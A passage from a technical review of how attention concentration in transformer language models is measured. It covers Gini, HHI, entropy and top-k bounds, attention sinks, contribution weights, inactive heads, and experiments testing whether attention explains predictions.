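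A shorter row also has a lower maximum Gini coefficient, which is 1 − 1/k for k weights. *Headphones on the wire* (2017), a study of music listening, divides the coefficient by this maximum when there are few items. This adjustment gives 0.741 for the top four weights (0.556 / 0.75) and 0.787 for all ten (0.708 / 0.9). Most of the fall from 0.708 to 0.556 therefore comes from the lower maximum.

Truncation can also raise the Gini coefficient. Suppose one token holds half the weight and 99 others share the rest equally. The Gini coefficient is 0.49 for the full row but rises to 0.72 for the top four weights, because truncation removes 96 of the 99 tokens that shared the other half.

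### Why top-k mass has to accompany the score

The renormalized scores measure inequality among the top k tokens, regardless of how much weight those tokens hold together. A second head might have four largest weights of 0.070, 0.010, 0.005 and 0.005, with another 182 tokens at 0.005 each. Its top four weights are exactly a tenth of the first head's, so it has the same top-4 Gini coefficient of 0.556 and the same renormalized HHI of 0.623. The top four tokens hold 90% of the weight in the first head but only 9% in the second. Over the full row, the second head's effective number of tokens is 104.

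Reporting the top-k mass M along with the renormalized HHI makes these heads easy to tell apart. Readers can then also recover the raw HHI by multiplying the renormalized HHI by M², which gives 0.81 × 0.623 = 0.505 for the first head and 0.0081 × 0.623 = 0.005 for the second.

Top-k mass also determines how far the renormalized row is from the original. Tzachristas and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the two rows (half the sum of the absolute differences) equals the mass left out, which is 0.10 for the first head and 0.91 for the second. *EntmaxKV* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, contains the same result and shows that the head's output vector changes by at most twice the mass left out times the length of the longest value vector. Tzachristas and colleagues give the exact size of this change, which is the mass left out times the distance between the weighted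 average of the kept tokens' value vectors and that of the dropped tokens' value vectors.

If those two averages are equal, truncation leaves the output unchanged, even if it changes the concentration score a lot. So if a model works equally well with only its top k weights, that is little evidence that the top-k Gini coefficient is close to the full one.

### How large the error can be

For the raw HHI, the stored weights are enough to limit the error. Number the weights from largest to smallest as b₁, b₂ and so on. None of the dropped weights exceeds bₖ, so replacing one factor in each dropped square by bₖ can only increase the sum:

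$$\text{HHI} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i^2 \;=\; \sum_{i=k+1}^{n} b_i^2 \;\le\; b_k \sum_{i=k+1}^{n} b_i \;=\; b_k\,(1 - M)$$

In the example, the bound is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and the actual error from leaving out the six small weights is 0.0018. The full HHI must lie between 0.505 and 0.510, and we can calculate this range without knowing the values or number of the small weights.

The same argument shows that renormalizing always overestimates the full HHI. Each of the top k weights is at least bₖ, so their squares add up to at least bₖM. Together with the bound above, this means the full HHI lies between the raw value S and S/M. The renormalized HHI is S/M², which is at least as large as S/M. Raw truncation is therefore the better estimate of the full row's HHI, and renormalized truncation is appropriate only for describing the top k tokens by themselves.

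The Gini coefficient has no equally tight guarantee, because it depends on the ranks of the dropped tokens as well as their weights. Its formula can be rewritten with ranks counted from the largest weight:

$$G = \frac{n+1}{n} - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,b_i$$

The top k terms of the sum are known. The remainder is largest if the dropped tokens share the missing mass equally and smallest if as few tokens as possible hold it, each with a weight of bₖ. If that takes j tokens, the two cases differ in their Gini coefficients by

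$$(1 - M)\,\frac{n - k - j}{n}$$

In the ten-token example, two tokens at 0.05 could hold the missing 0.10, so the full Gini coefficient could be anywhere from 0.700 to 0.740. In a long text, the fraction approaches 1, so the uncertainty is nearly equal to the mass left out. The bound for the HHI has the extra factor bₖ, which is at most M/k and therefore small when k is large.

*Kascade* (2025), a paper on speeding up long-context models, reports that the top 256 tokens held 95% of the weight in almost all layers and heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one question-answering dataset. No token outside the top 256 can then have a weight above 0.95/256, or 0.0037, so leaving those tokens out lowers the raw HHI by less than 0.0002. The full Gini coefficient could still vary by almost 0.05. Without a record of the text length, it could vary much more, since every additional token with negligible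 weight raises it.

### Published top-k formulas

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, define several top-k scores side by side. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. For each feature, Liu and Deng compute a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, which states how strongly the feature pushes the model towards or away from producing that token. From these scores s they calculate, among other things,

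$$H_k = -\sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top-}k} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

$$\text{Mass}_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} s_i}{\sum_{j:\,s_j>0} s_j}$$

The temperature τ is 1 by default. For the top-k Gini coefficient, Liu and Deng apply the ranked formula from the previous section to the k largest scores. Both the entropy and the Gini coefficient are renormalized in the sense used here, since neither depends on the scores outside the top k. Only the mass compares the top k with the rest. Liu and Deng also calculate the coefficient of variation (CV) of the top k scores. For attention weights, this would contain the same information as the renormalized HHI, which equals (1 + CV²)/k.

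The entropy formula includes a softmax because its input is a list of scores. Attention weights have already been through a softmax, and a second one would flatten them. For the top four weights in the example, it would raise entropy from 55% to 97% of its maximum. The Gini formula has no softmax, so it should be applied to the weights, not the scores that produced them. Adding 10 to each of the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 leaves their softmax entropy unchanged but lowers their Gini coefficient from 0.18 to 0.05.

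Liu and Deng dropped the Gini coefficient before their final analysis. They compared 23 candidate measures, found that many were highly correlated, and kept three: the entropy of the top 100 scores and two measures of how similar the top ten tokens are to one another.

### Averaging heads before or after scoring

As with queries, it matters whether heads are averaged before or after the score is computed. If two heads each put all their weight on a different token, each has an HHI of 1, but their averaged row has an HHI of 0.5.

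Averaging first can never give the higher score. For H heads with rows aʰ and an average row ā,

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{HHI}(a^h) - \text{HHI}(\bar a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i^h - \bar a_i)^2$$

The right-hand side is a sum of squares that measures how much the heads' rows differ, so it is zero when all heads have identical rows and positive otherwise. Mathematicians call an index with this property convex.

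The Gini coefficient is convex too. For rows that add up to 1, it is the sum of the absolute differences between all ordered pairs of weights, divided by 2n, and the absolute difference between two averages is never larger than the average absolute difference. Averaging the heads before computing the coefficient gives the same result as averaging their coefficients if all heads rank the tokens in the same order, even if their weights differ. Averaging the heads first can also lower the coefficient very little when they disagree completely. With ten tokens, the two heads above have Gini coefficients of 0.9 each and 0.8 after averaging. With 1,000 tokens, the coefficient only drops from 0.999 to 0.998, while the HHI still drops by half.

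Averaging first raises entropy, which also indicates less concentration. Published papers average at different stages. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the heads of one layer, layer 20 by default, before computing entropy. Muhtar and colleagues compute entropy for each query in each head, then average over queries, and then over heads and layers. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* also computes entropy for each row separately, but averages only over the queries that predict the first three tokens of an answer. If 32 heads each attended to a different single token, entropy would be 0 by the method of Muhtar and colleagues and 3.47 by the method that averages heads first. Entropy values from these papers are therefore not comparable, even where the formula is identical.

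Averaging the heads' weights before scoring makes sense for estimating how many tokens a whole layer draws on, while scoring each head before averaging makes sense for estimating how selective the heads are. But an averaged row can be misleading about which tokens matter. If one head has weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.4 on three tokens and another has 0, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The third token has the highest average weight, although it doesn't have the highest weight in either head.

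If heads are scored before averaging, the average effective number differs from the effective number that corresponds to the average HHI. Suppose one head attends to a single token and another attends equally to 50. Their effective numbers average 25.5. Their HHIs, 1 and 0.02, average 0.51, which corresponds to an effective number of only 1.96. The results differ because the focused head contributes most of the average HHI, while the diffuse head contributes most of the average effective number.

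Any average can hide a few specialized heads. Liu and Deng avoid this in a separate test that simulates how strongly one feature would attend to the others. They call a feature a "query specialist" if its ten largest simulated weights add up to more than 0.95 in at least one head. On average, few features exceed this threshold in any given head, but many exceed it in at least one.

### Flattening a whole attention matrix

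Some researchers skip row-by-row scoring and compute one Gini coefficient over all the entries in a head's attention matrix. In a decoder model, this produces inequality where there is none. Take four tokens and a head that spreads its attention evenly at every position:

| Query | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Gini of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | masked | masked | masked | 0 |
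| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | masked | masked | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | masked | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The ten unmasked weights have a Gini coefficient of 0.25 when pooled, or 0.53 if the six masked positions count as zeros. Early rows have fewer unmasked weights than late rows but the same total, so their weights are larger. The problem gets worse with length, and for uniform attention over a long text the two figures approach 1/3 and 2/3.

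The HHI is easier to interpret after flattening. Dividing every entry by n, the number of rows, makes the matrix add up to 1. Its HHI is then the average HHI of the rows divided by n, and masked zeros have no effect.

*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* flattens all n² attention values of a head, then divides each head's Gini coefficient by the sum over all heads to get the head's share of influence on the explanation. Standard vision transformers have no causal mask, so every row has the same length and uniform attention correctly scores zero. The flattened coefficient can still exceed the average of the row coefficients. If two of four queries each attend to one token and the other two attend evenly to all four, that average is 0.375, but the flattened coefficient is 0.56 because it also includes differences between queries.

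In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, from August 2026, Bao, Qi and colleagues avoid the causal-mask problem by computing a Gini coefficient for each row from only the unmasked weights, then dividing it by its maximum possible value. Uniform attention then scores 0 and attention to a single token scores 1 at every position. For its other measures, which treat attention as a network of connections between tokens, the study first averages the heads' matrices. In Llama-3.2-3B, the Gini coefficient showed the same broad differences between simple and chaotic number sequences as the network measures, but separated the types of sequence less clearly.

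The researchers also drop the start-of-text marker, if the model adds one, and rescale the remaining weights. This can change the scores more than their other choices do. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the average entropy of attention in LLaMA-8B rose from 1.21 to 2.61 when they left out the first token.

Even this row-wise average is difficult to compare across texts of different lengths. Bao and colleagues compare contexts of 100 to 2,000 tokens, which they build by extending the same sequences. Because of the causal mask, the first 100 rows are identical at every length, so any change in the average comes from the rows added later. Those rows are longer, and added tokens with almost no weight raise the Gini coefficient even after division by its maximum, as in the earlier example with 90 extra tokens.

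## Measurements in trained models: how concentrated attention is, and the role of the first token

In the trained language models measured so far, a small share of tokens usually receives most of the attention weight. The first token in the text accounts for much of this concentration. It can receive most of a head's weight while adding little to the head's output, so a published concentration score depends heavily on whether it includes that token.

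### Levels by layer and task

*Can an Easy-to-Hard Curriculum Make Reasoning Emerge in Small Language Models?* reports an attention Gini coefficient of 0.863 for a GPT-2 model, averaged over heads, queries and 1,000 reasoning prompts. A second copy, trained on exercises of increasing difficulty, scored 0.860. In the first model, attention was less concentrated in the early layers (0.817) than in the middle (0.882) or late layers (0.891). Entropy fell from 1.34 in the early layers to 0.86 in the late ones.

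These levels are hard to interpret. The paper describes a 12-layer model but gives results for 24 layers, and 0.863 is the unweighted average of three blocks of 4, 8 and 12 layers. Weighting the blocks by size gives 0.876. The paper also doesn't specify whether masked positions count as zeros. They probably do, because without them the maximum possible Gini coefficient, 1 − 1/i for a row of i weights, averages 0.863 over 29 tokens (the average length of a question plus its answer in this dataset), which is below the 0.891 reported for the late layers. If masked zeros do count, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 29 tokens has a coefficient of 0.48.

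*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) measures concentration by counting how many tokens it takes to reach 75% of the attention weight. The researchers ran Llama-3-8B on 50 texts of 4,000 tokens, assembled from Wikipedia excerpts, and examined the last token's row in every head. A small number of tokens was usually enough, especially in the deeper layers, and attention was least concentrated in the first layer. Although the two studies use different models and indices, both found the most even attention early in the network.

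The same study tested how many of these weights the model needs by limiting each head, during generation, to the k tokens with the highest scores. On RULER, a set of 13 long-text tasks, a version of Llama-3-8B could reach 95% of its normal score with k at about 1% of the text length or less. The abstract gives a looser figure of under 2%, which also covers two other benchmarks. But performance did not rise steadily with k. At 131,072 tokens, the model scored 73.6 with k = 128, 63.6 with k = 512 and 75.2 with full attention, so the 1% figure is only a rough guide at that length.

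The other 99% of tokens may still have been relevant. In a test with a single fact hidden among a million tokens, the model first read the whole text with full attention and used top-k selection only to generate the answer. Ten tokens per head were enough, but the vectors of those ten could already contain information from many others.

The share of tokens needed varied widely between types of task. The researchers compared it with attention entropy, which they averaged over the first ten generated tokens of 50 samples per type:

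| Task | Share of tokens needed for 95% of normal performance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact | 0.001% | 1.93 |
| Tracking variables | 0.11% | 2.11 |
| Answering questions | 0.23% | 2.27 |
| Finding facts, harder versions | 0.27% | 2.33 |
| Counting words | 8.87% | 2.68 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.85, but this is weak evidence because, with only five points, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.99. The ordering is stronger evidence, since entropy ranks all five tasks correctly. However, entropy is a poor guide to how large k should be. Between the first task and the last, the entropy-based effective number of tokens rises only from about 7 to 15, while the share of tokens needed rises almost 9,000-fold.

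### Making attention sparser after training

In December 2025, Draye, Lei and colleagues tested how many of a trained model's attention connections they could remove without making its predictions worse (*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*). They added a gate to every connection between two tokens, which multiplies the softmax weight by 1 if open and by 0 if closed. The probability that a gate is open depends on the query and the key. They then trained the model further to minimize the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss at its original level.

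In GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters, only 0.2 to 0.3% of connections stayed open on texts of 64 tokens. At 0.3%, a head has about 6 open connections across all 64 queries, or about 12 if the percentage counts masked positions, so most queries in a typical head attend to nothing.

The models' circuits, the sets of components that carry out a particular task, also became smaller. The researchers looked for these circuits by swapping internal values between a correct prompt and an altered one. On two standard test tasks, the sparse models needed about a third as many heads to recover 90% of the original effect on a single prompt. They also needed 50 to 100 times fewer connections between heads to account for 90% of the total importance score. For circuits averaged over hundreds of prompts, this reduction in connections was 20- to 50-fold.

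This experiment shows that a model can reach the same loss with very different levels of attention sparsity. The extra training changed how the model works, so the result doesn't show that the original model relied on only a few connections. When Draye and colleagues kept only the top k attention weights in the original models, without retraining, the loss rose significantly.

This result and the long-context study's can both hold because the two studies measured different things. Draye and colleagues measured the probability a model gives each next token in a short text, while the long-context study mostly measured whether a model completed a task. A model can become less sure of many words and still choose the right answer.

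### How researchers found attention sinks

Xiao and colleagues discovered attention sinks in 2023 while trying to reduce the memory that models need for very long texts. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), storing only the most recent tokens worked until the first few tokens of the text dropped out of memory, at which point perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude. Also keeping the first four tokens restored perplexity to its earlier level.

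Softmax helps explain why losing such tokens can be so harmful, because it makes the weights in each row add up to 1. If the first token holds 70% of a row's weight and is removed, each remaining weight becomes 3.3 times as large. A head that was adding very little to the model's internal vectors then adds much more.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured how common sinks are. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token's weight, averaged over all queries in a 64-token text, was above 0.3. The table gives the share of heads that met this condition.

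| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Most heads still have a sink when the text is random, so the first token doesn't need to mean anything in context. Gu and colleagues explain the last column mathematically. They prove that in models that encode only the distance between tokens, such as Mistral and LLaMA, identical tokens at the start of a text get identical internal vectors. No token stands out, so the attention weight spreads across them. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, so its first token can stand out even when every token is the same.

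The percentages depend on the threshold and the text length. Gu and colleagues found that fewer heads qualify as texts get longer, and they acknowledge there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

### When and why sinks emerge

To see when sinks emerge, Gu and colleagues trained LLaMA-style models with about 60 million parameters. In their standard setup, sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps into a run of 20,000, and 18% of heads had one by the end. A lower learning rate delayed them, and no sinks appeared when the researchers greatly reduced the training data. When they replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink moved mostly to the second token.

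The first token gets a high attention weight mainly because of the direction of its key vector. In LLaMA3-8B, this key is shorter than other keys, but it points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so its dot product with them is large. The first token's value vector is also short, so a head can give the token a high weight without changing the head's output much.

Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by giving every head an extra learned key with a value vector of zero. Sinks formed on the extra key in 73% of heads and never on the first token, and the model's loss barely changed. When they gave the extra key a long value vector instead, the sinks moved back to the first token. Both results suggest that heads use the sink to place weight where it adds little to the output.

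They also tested whether sinks form because the attention weights must add up to 1. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token independently, sinks almost vanished (0.4% of heads). When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to add up to 1, sinks returned in 30% of heads. In a model with 1 billion parameters, switching from softmax to unscaled sigmoid attention reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. These results are strong evidence that requiring the weights to add up to 1 is a major cause of sinks, at least in models of this size.

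### Competing accounts of what sinks do

The most common explanation is that the sink lets a head do nothing when no token is relevant. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes a related view, that attending to the sink limits how much information the layers mix between tokens. It also cites research on models that process images, arguing that the sink carries information about the whole input and affects the output. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* mentions another possibility, that the model stores information at the sink and retrieves it later.

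Measuring attention weights cannot settle this dispute, because all these accounts predict a high weight on the first token. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the sink's value vector, or change it and observe the effect.

Sinks don't always stay at the start of the text. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) discusses diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right. Their sinks can move between positions and often fall on blank spaces or on placeholders for missing words, so leaving out the first token would not remove the sink's effect.

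### How the first token changes concentration scores

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that the first token receives an average attention weight of 0.708 over all layers, heads and queries. This figure alone sets a minimum for the mean HHI. A row's HHI can't be smaller than the square of its first weight. The average of those squares, in turn, can't be smaller than the square of their average. With bars for averages over all rows,

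$$\overline{\text{HHI}} \;\ge\; \overline{a_1^2} \;\ge\; \left(\overline{a_1}\right)^2 = 0.708^2 = 0.501$$

The mean HHI is therefore at least 0.50, which corresponds to an effective number of at most two tokens, however the remaining attention is distributed. If the first token's weight varies between rows, this minimum is higher by the variance of that weight.

The sink also raises the Gini coefficient. If the first token in a row of n tokens has weight a₁, the coefficient is lowest when the other tokens share the remaining weight equally, and it then equals a₁ − 1/n. With an average a₁ of 0.708, the mean Gini coefficient over a text of 512 tokens must be at least 0.69. A high average of either index is therefore weak evidence of how selectively heads attend to the rest of the text.

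The ten-weight row from the earlier sections shows how much the result depends on one token. Suppose the weight of 0.70 belongs to the first token of the text:

| Weights scored | Gini | HHI | Effective number | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.708 | 0.507 | 1.97 | 1.185 |
| Without the first token, rescaled | 0.400 | 0.187 | 5.36 | 1.912 |

Entropy rises because a row's total entropy combines two separate things:

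$$H = h(a_1) + (1 - a_1)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

Here h(a₁) is the entropy of the split between the first token and everything else, and H_rest is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling them to sum to 1. In the example, the total entropy is 0.611 + 0.30 × 1.912 = 1.185. The more weight the first token receives, the less the pattern among the other tokens affects the total.

For the LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, Cunningham and Muça Cirone report an entropy of 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it. These values correspond to about 3.4 and 13.6 equally weighted tokens. The first is appropriate for describing how the head divides all its weight, and the second for describing how selective it is among the tokens that are more likely to carry meaning.

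Removing the sink also hides how much weight it took, so the most informative approach is to report the first-token share separately from the concentration of attention among the remaining tokens. Xue and colleagues do a version of this by reporting the average first-token weight alongside their concentration score, which helps readers tell whether a high score comes from the sink.

### Newer designs that weaken sinks

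Some recent models give heads another way to do nothing. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned sink term to the softmax. With z for the scaled scores and s for the learned term, the weights are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\exp(s) + \sum_{n \le i} \exp(z_{in})}$$

The weights on real tokens now add up to less than 1, because the learned term takes a share without contributing a value vector. If this term absorbs the 0.70 in the example, the HHI of the nine remaining weights is 0.017, or 0.187 if they are rescaled to sum to 1. Neither number is comparable with the 0.507 of an ordinary model whose first token holds that weight.

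Such a term doesn't always replace the first token as the sink. In a test reported in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the learned term absorbed much of the weight in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the term out of their final design, partly for this reason.

Gated attention, which Qwen3-Next uses, instead multiplies a head's output by a gate that depends on the input, so the head can produce almost nothing without sending its weight to a sink. *One Token Is Enough* notes that gating can suppress sinks but adds parameters and complexity. Gating also makes the attention weights a poorer guide to how active a head is, because they still add up to 1 when the gate is nearly closed.

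These differences make it risky to compare concentration between model families. A gated model could have a much lower mean HHI than an older one because it has no sink, even if both attend to the same words. Leaving out only the start-of-text marker, as *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* does, causes a similar problem, because in a model that adds no marker, the first ordinary token can become the sink and remain in the score.

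### From attention weights to contribution weights

To allow for value vectors of different lengths, Kobayashi and colleagues introduced value-norm weighting in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). It multiplies each attention weight by the length of the token's transformed value vector. Cunningham and Muça Cirone build on this by also taking direction into account. They first apply the head's output matrix to each value vector, which gives the vector that the head would actually add to the layer's output, written ṽ. The contribution weight of token j to the output o at position i is

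$$c_{ij} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Within a head, the contributions add up to 1, but a single contribution can be negative or greater than 1. The following example uses invented vectors with two dimensions:

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Share by weight × length | Contribution |
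|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.12 | −0.19 |
| Second | 0.20 | (2, 0) | 0.70 | 1.11 |
| Third | 0.10 | (0, 1) | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The head's output is (0.33, 0.10). The first token has the most attention weight, but its short value vector points away from the output, so it makes the output slightly smaller.

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's average share falls from 0.708 by attention weight to 0.159 with value-norm weighting and 0.142 by contribution, which compares each token with the combined output of all heads in a layer. The exact values are uncertain because the paper prints the same three numbers for the models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which may be a copying error.

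The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, does not fit the paper's statement that contribution weights reduce the first token's share further than value-norm weighting. In this model, the first token's share is 0.632 by attention weight, 0.147 by value-norm weighting and 0.243 by contribution weight. In every model, the first token's contribution weight is less than half its attention weight.

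Attention weights are also an imperfect guide to how much the tokens after the first contribute. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, they explain 45% of the variation in contribution among these tokens, or 83% when multiplied by the cosine. With the first token included, attention weights alone explain only 5.5%.

Contributions are less concentrated than attention weights when the first token is included, but more concentrated when it is excluded. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the entropy with the first token is 1.79 for absolute contributions and 1.21 for attention. Without it, the values are 2.27 and 2.61. Attention weights therefore overstate how concentrated a head's sources are overall, mainly because of the first-token sink, and slightly understate how concentrated they are among the remaining tokens.

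### Removal tests of contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether contribution weights identify the tokens that a model needs. They ran Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on mathematics problems and web pages of up to 512 tokens. In every head, they ranked tokens by their average score over later positions, then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero. They compared four scores: attention weight, attention weight times value length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute contribution.

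The main tests protected sink tokens from removal. In these tests, contribution weights did best on all four models and attention weights did worst. Removing tokens with high contributions damaged predictions more than removing tokens that the other methods ranked highly, and removing tokens with low contributions damaged predictions less than removing the tokens they ranked low. Adding the cosine produced the largest improvement. On multiple-choice and reading tasks, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept its normal accuracy at higher removal rates when the researchers chose tokens by contribution.

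The result changes when sink tokens can be removed. Deleting the tokens with the highest attention weights then makes the models collapse immediately, while deleting those with the highest contributions degrades them more gradually. In removal tests, a ranking is usually considered more faithful if deleting its top tokens does more damage, so attention weights would be the better measure here. Cunningham and Muça Cirone instead interpret the collapse as a flaw in attention weights, because the sink carries little meaning.

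Both interpretations are reasonable, but they define importance differently. There is good reason to exclude the sink when measuring which words influenced an answer, but it must be included when measuring which vectors are essential to the model. A token with a small or negative contribution can still be essential, because its vector may cancel part of the output.

In a second experiment, Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, leaving its attention weight in place. Perplexity rose steadily, whereas shrinking an already short vector should have had little effect if the sink were only a harmless place to put spare weight.

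They argue that the sink actively suppresses information. Its value vector points slightly against those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The other tokens' value vectors have an average cosine of about 0.2 with one another, so small weights on many of these tokens would add up in a shared direction, and the sink cancels part of that sum.

For example, suppose a head spreads its non-sink weight evenly over many tokens whose value vectors have length 1, and the sink's value vector has length 0.2. With the cosines above, the head's output has length 0.45 when the sink gets no weight, 0.20 when it gets all the weight, and 0.14 when it gets 75%. The output is therefore smallest when some weight remains on other tokens.

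The rise in perplexity doesn't prove that the model needs the sink for cancellation. Later layers may have adapted to receiving the sink's vector, in which case removing it would raise perplexity whatever its direction. A plot of one head's outputs supports cancellation more directly. When the sink's vector was set to zero, the small outputs moved into the direction that the other tokens share.

### Inactive heads

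Attention weights show where a head attends, but not whether the model needs that head. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested this in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. It compared 12 ways of identifying inactive heads, including the average weight on the first token, the entropy of the attention weights, the length of the value vectors and the length of the head's output. For each input, the researchers set the output of every head that passed a chosen threshold to zero, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

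Selecting heads by first-token weight made it possible to switch off an average of 4.61% of them while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. With the best of the other methods for each model, the average was 12.18%. That method usually selected heads by the length of their output relative to other heads in the same layer. The difference was largest in the OLMo-2 family. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, 1.46% of heads could be switched off using first-token weight, compared with 19.54% using the best other method.

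The 12.18% figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses whichever method worked best on the same test. In three of the 14 models, first-token weight did slightly better than all the alternatives. But relative output length was among the top three methods in 13 models, so its advantage doesn't depend on a few lucky choices.

These results also show that a head with a sink can still be active. Gu and colleagues found sinks in 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could switch off only 17% of heads in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B within their accuracy limit. A head can send most of its weight to the first token on most queries and still be useful on the rest.

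First-token weight also varies with the kind of text. Marking 15% of heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as inactive required a first-token weight threshold of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. For relative output length, the thresholds were almost the same, at 0.457 and 0.435. The heads marked by first-token weight were also in different layers. On MMLU, more than 60% of the heads in layer 23 qualified, while on PIQA many were in the early layers, including more than half of those in layer 3.

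## Experiments on whether attention weights explain a prediction

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most of the models they tested were small recurrent networks, and the rest were mainly versions of BERT, an encoder model in which every token can attend to every other token. These models are now out of date, and the numerical results don't carry over to today's large decoder models, but the test designs and proofs still apply.

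A typical recurrent network in these studies reads a text in both directions and produces one hidden vector per word. A single attention layer gives each hidden vector a weight, and a classifier makes its prediction from the weighted sum. This gives one row of weights per text, so there are no heads or layers to average over.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on text classification, question answering and logical inference. They compared attention weights with the gradient, which is the rate at which the prediction changes with a word's input, and with leave-one-out, which is the change in the prediction after deleting the word. They measured how closely the word rankings agreed using Kendall's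 τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

In the recurrent networks, the average τ across datasets ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out. Attention agreed with gradients much better in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, with τ between 0.48 and 0.84. This is probably because a recurrent network's hidden vector at one word also contains information from the others, so the attention weight on that vector isn't a weight on that word alone.

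Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, so a long tail of irrelevant words in arbitrary order can lower it. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but noted that gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention. They also said that attention might agree with the other measures on the top few words. The HHI mostly reflects the largest weights, so a low τ over the whole row is weaker evidence against it than against the Gini coefficient.

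### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden vectors fixed. They shuffled each row of weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the model gave most weight to "waste" and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006.

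They then searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but barely change the prediction. For classification, they let the predicted probabilities change by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between rows by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical rows and 0.69 for rows that put their weight on entirely different tokens. For the same film review, they found weights that were higher for "was" than for "waste", and the prediction was again 0.01. Many texts had adversarial weights close to the maximum divergence.

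The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records. When the network predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few specific words were decisive.

Shuffling the attention weights among tokens does not change the Gini coefficient, the HHI, entropy or top-k mass, because these measures depend only on the values of the weights. A shuffled row that highlights unrelated words therefore has the same concentration score as the model's original row.

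The shuffling experiment also tests whether concentrated attention means that a prediction depends on a few tokens. If it did, moving a very large weight to a random word should change the output. Jain and Wallace found that shuffling made little difference to the output for many texts with a large top weight. The attention weights for these texts must also have had a high HHI, because the top weight was so large.

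### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention correctly ranks the hidden vectors by their importance to the prediction, regardless of which words the vectors' information came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and ran the classifier again. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers.

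The first test removed only the largest attention weight. In a model whose final attention layer usually covered ten or fewer sentences, this changed the decision in only about 9 to 14% of texts. Removing a random weight changed it even less often, so the largest weight mattered more than average.

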